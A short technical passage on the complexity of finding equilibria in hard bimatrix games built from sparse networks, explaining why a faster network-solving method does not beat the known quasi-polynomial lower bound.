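Babichenko and colleagues build their hard bimatrix games from networks of this kind, with log n of order √M. Solving the network now takes time $n^{O(\log n/\sqrt{\log\log n})}$. At n = $2^{1000}$, √(log log n) is about 3.2, far smaller than the hidden constants. The saving doesn't affect the bound $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$, because the tilde hides powers of log log n. An arbitrary bimatrix game need not come from a sparse network, so this method doesn't speed up the general search.
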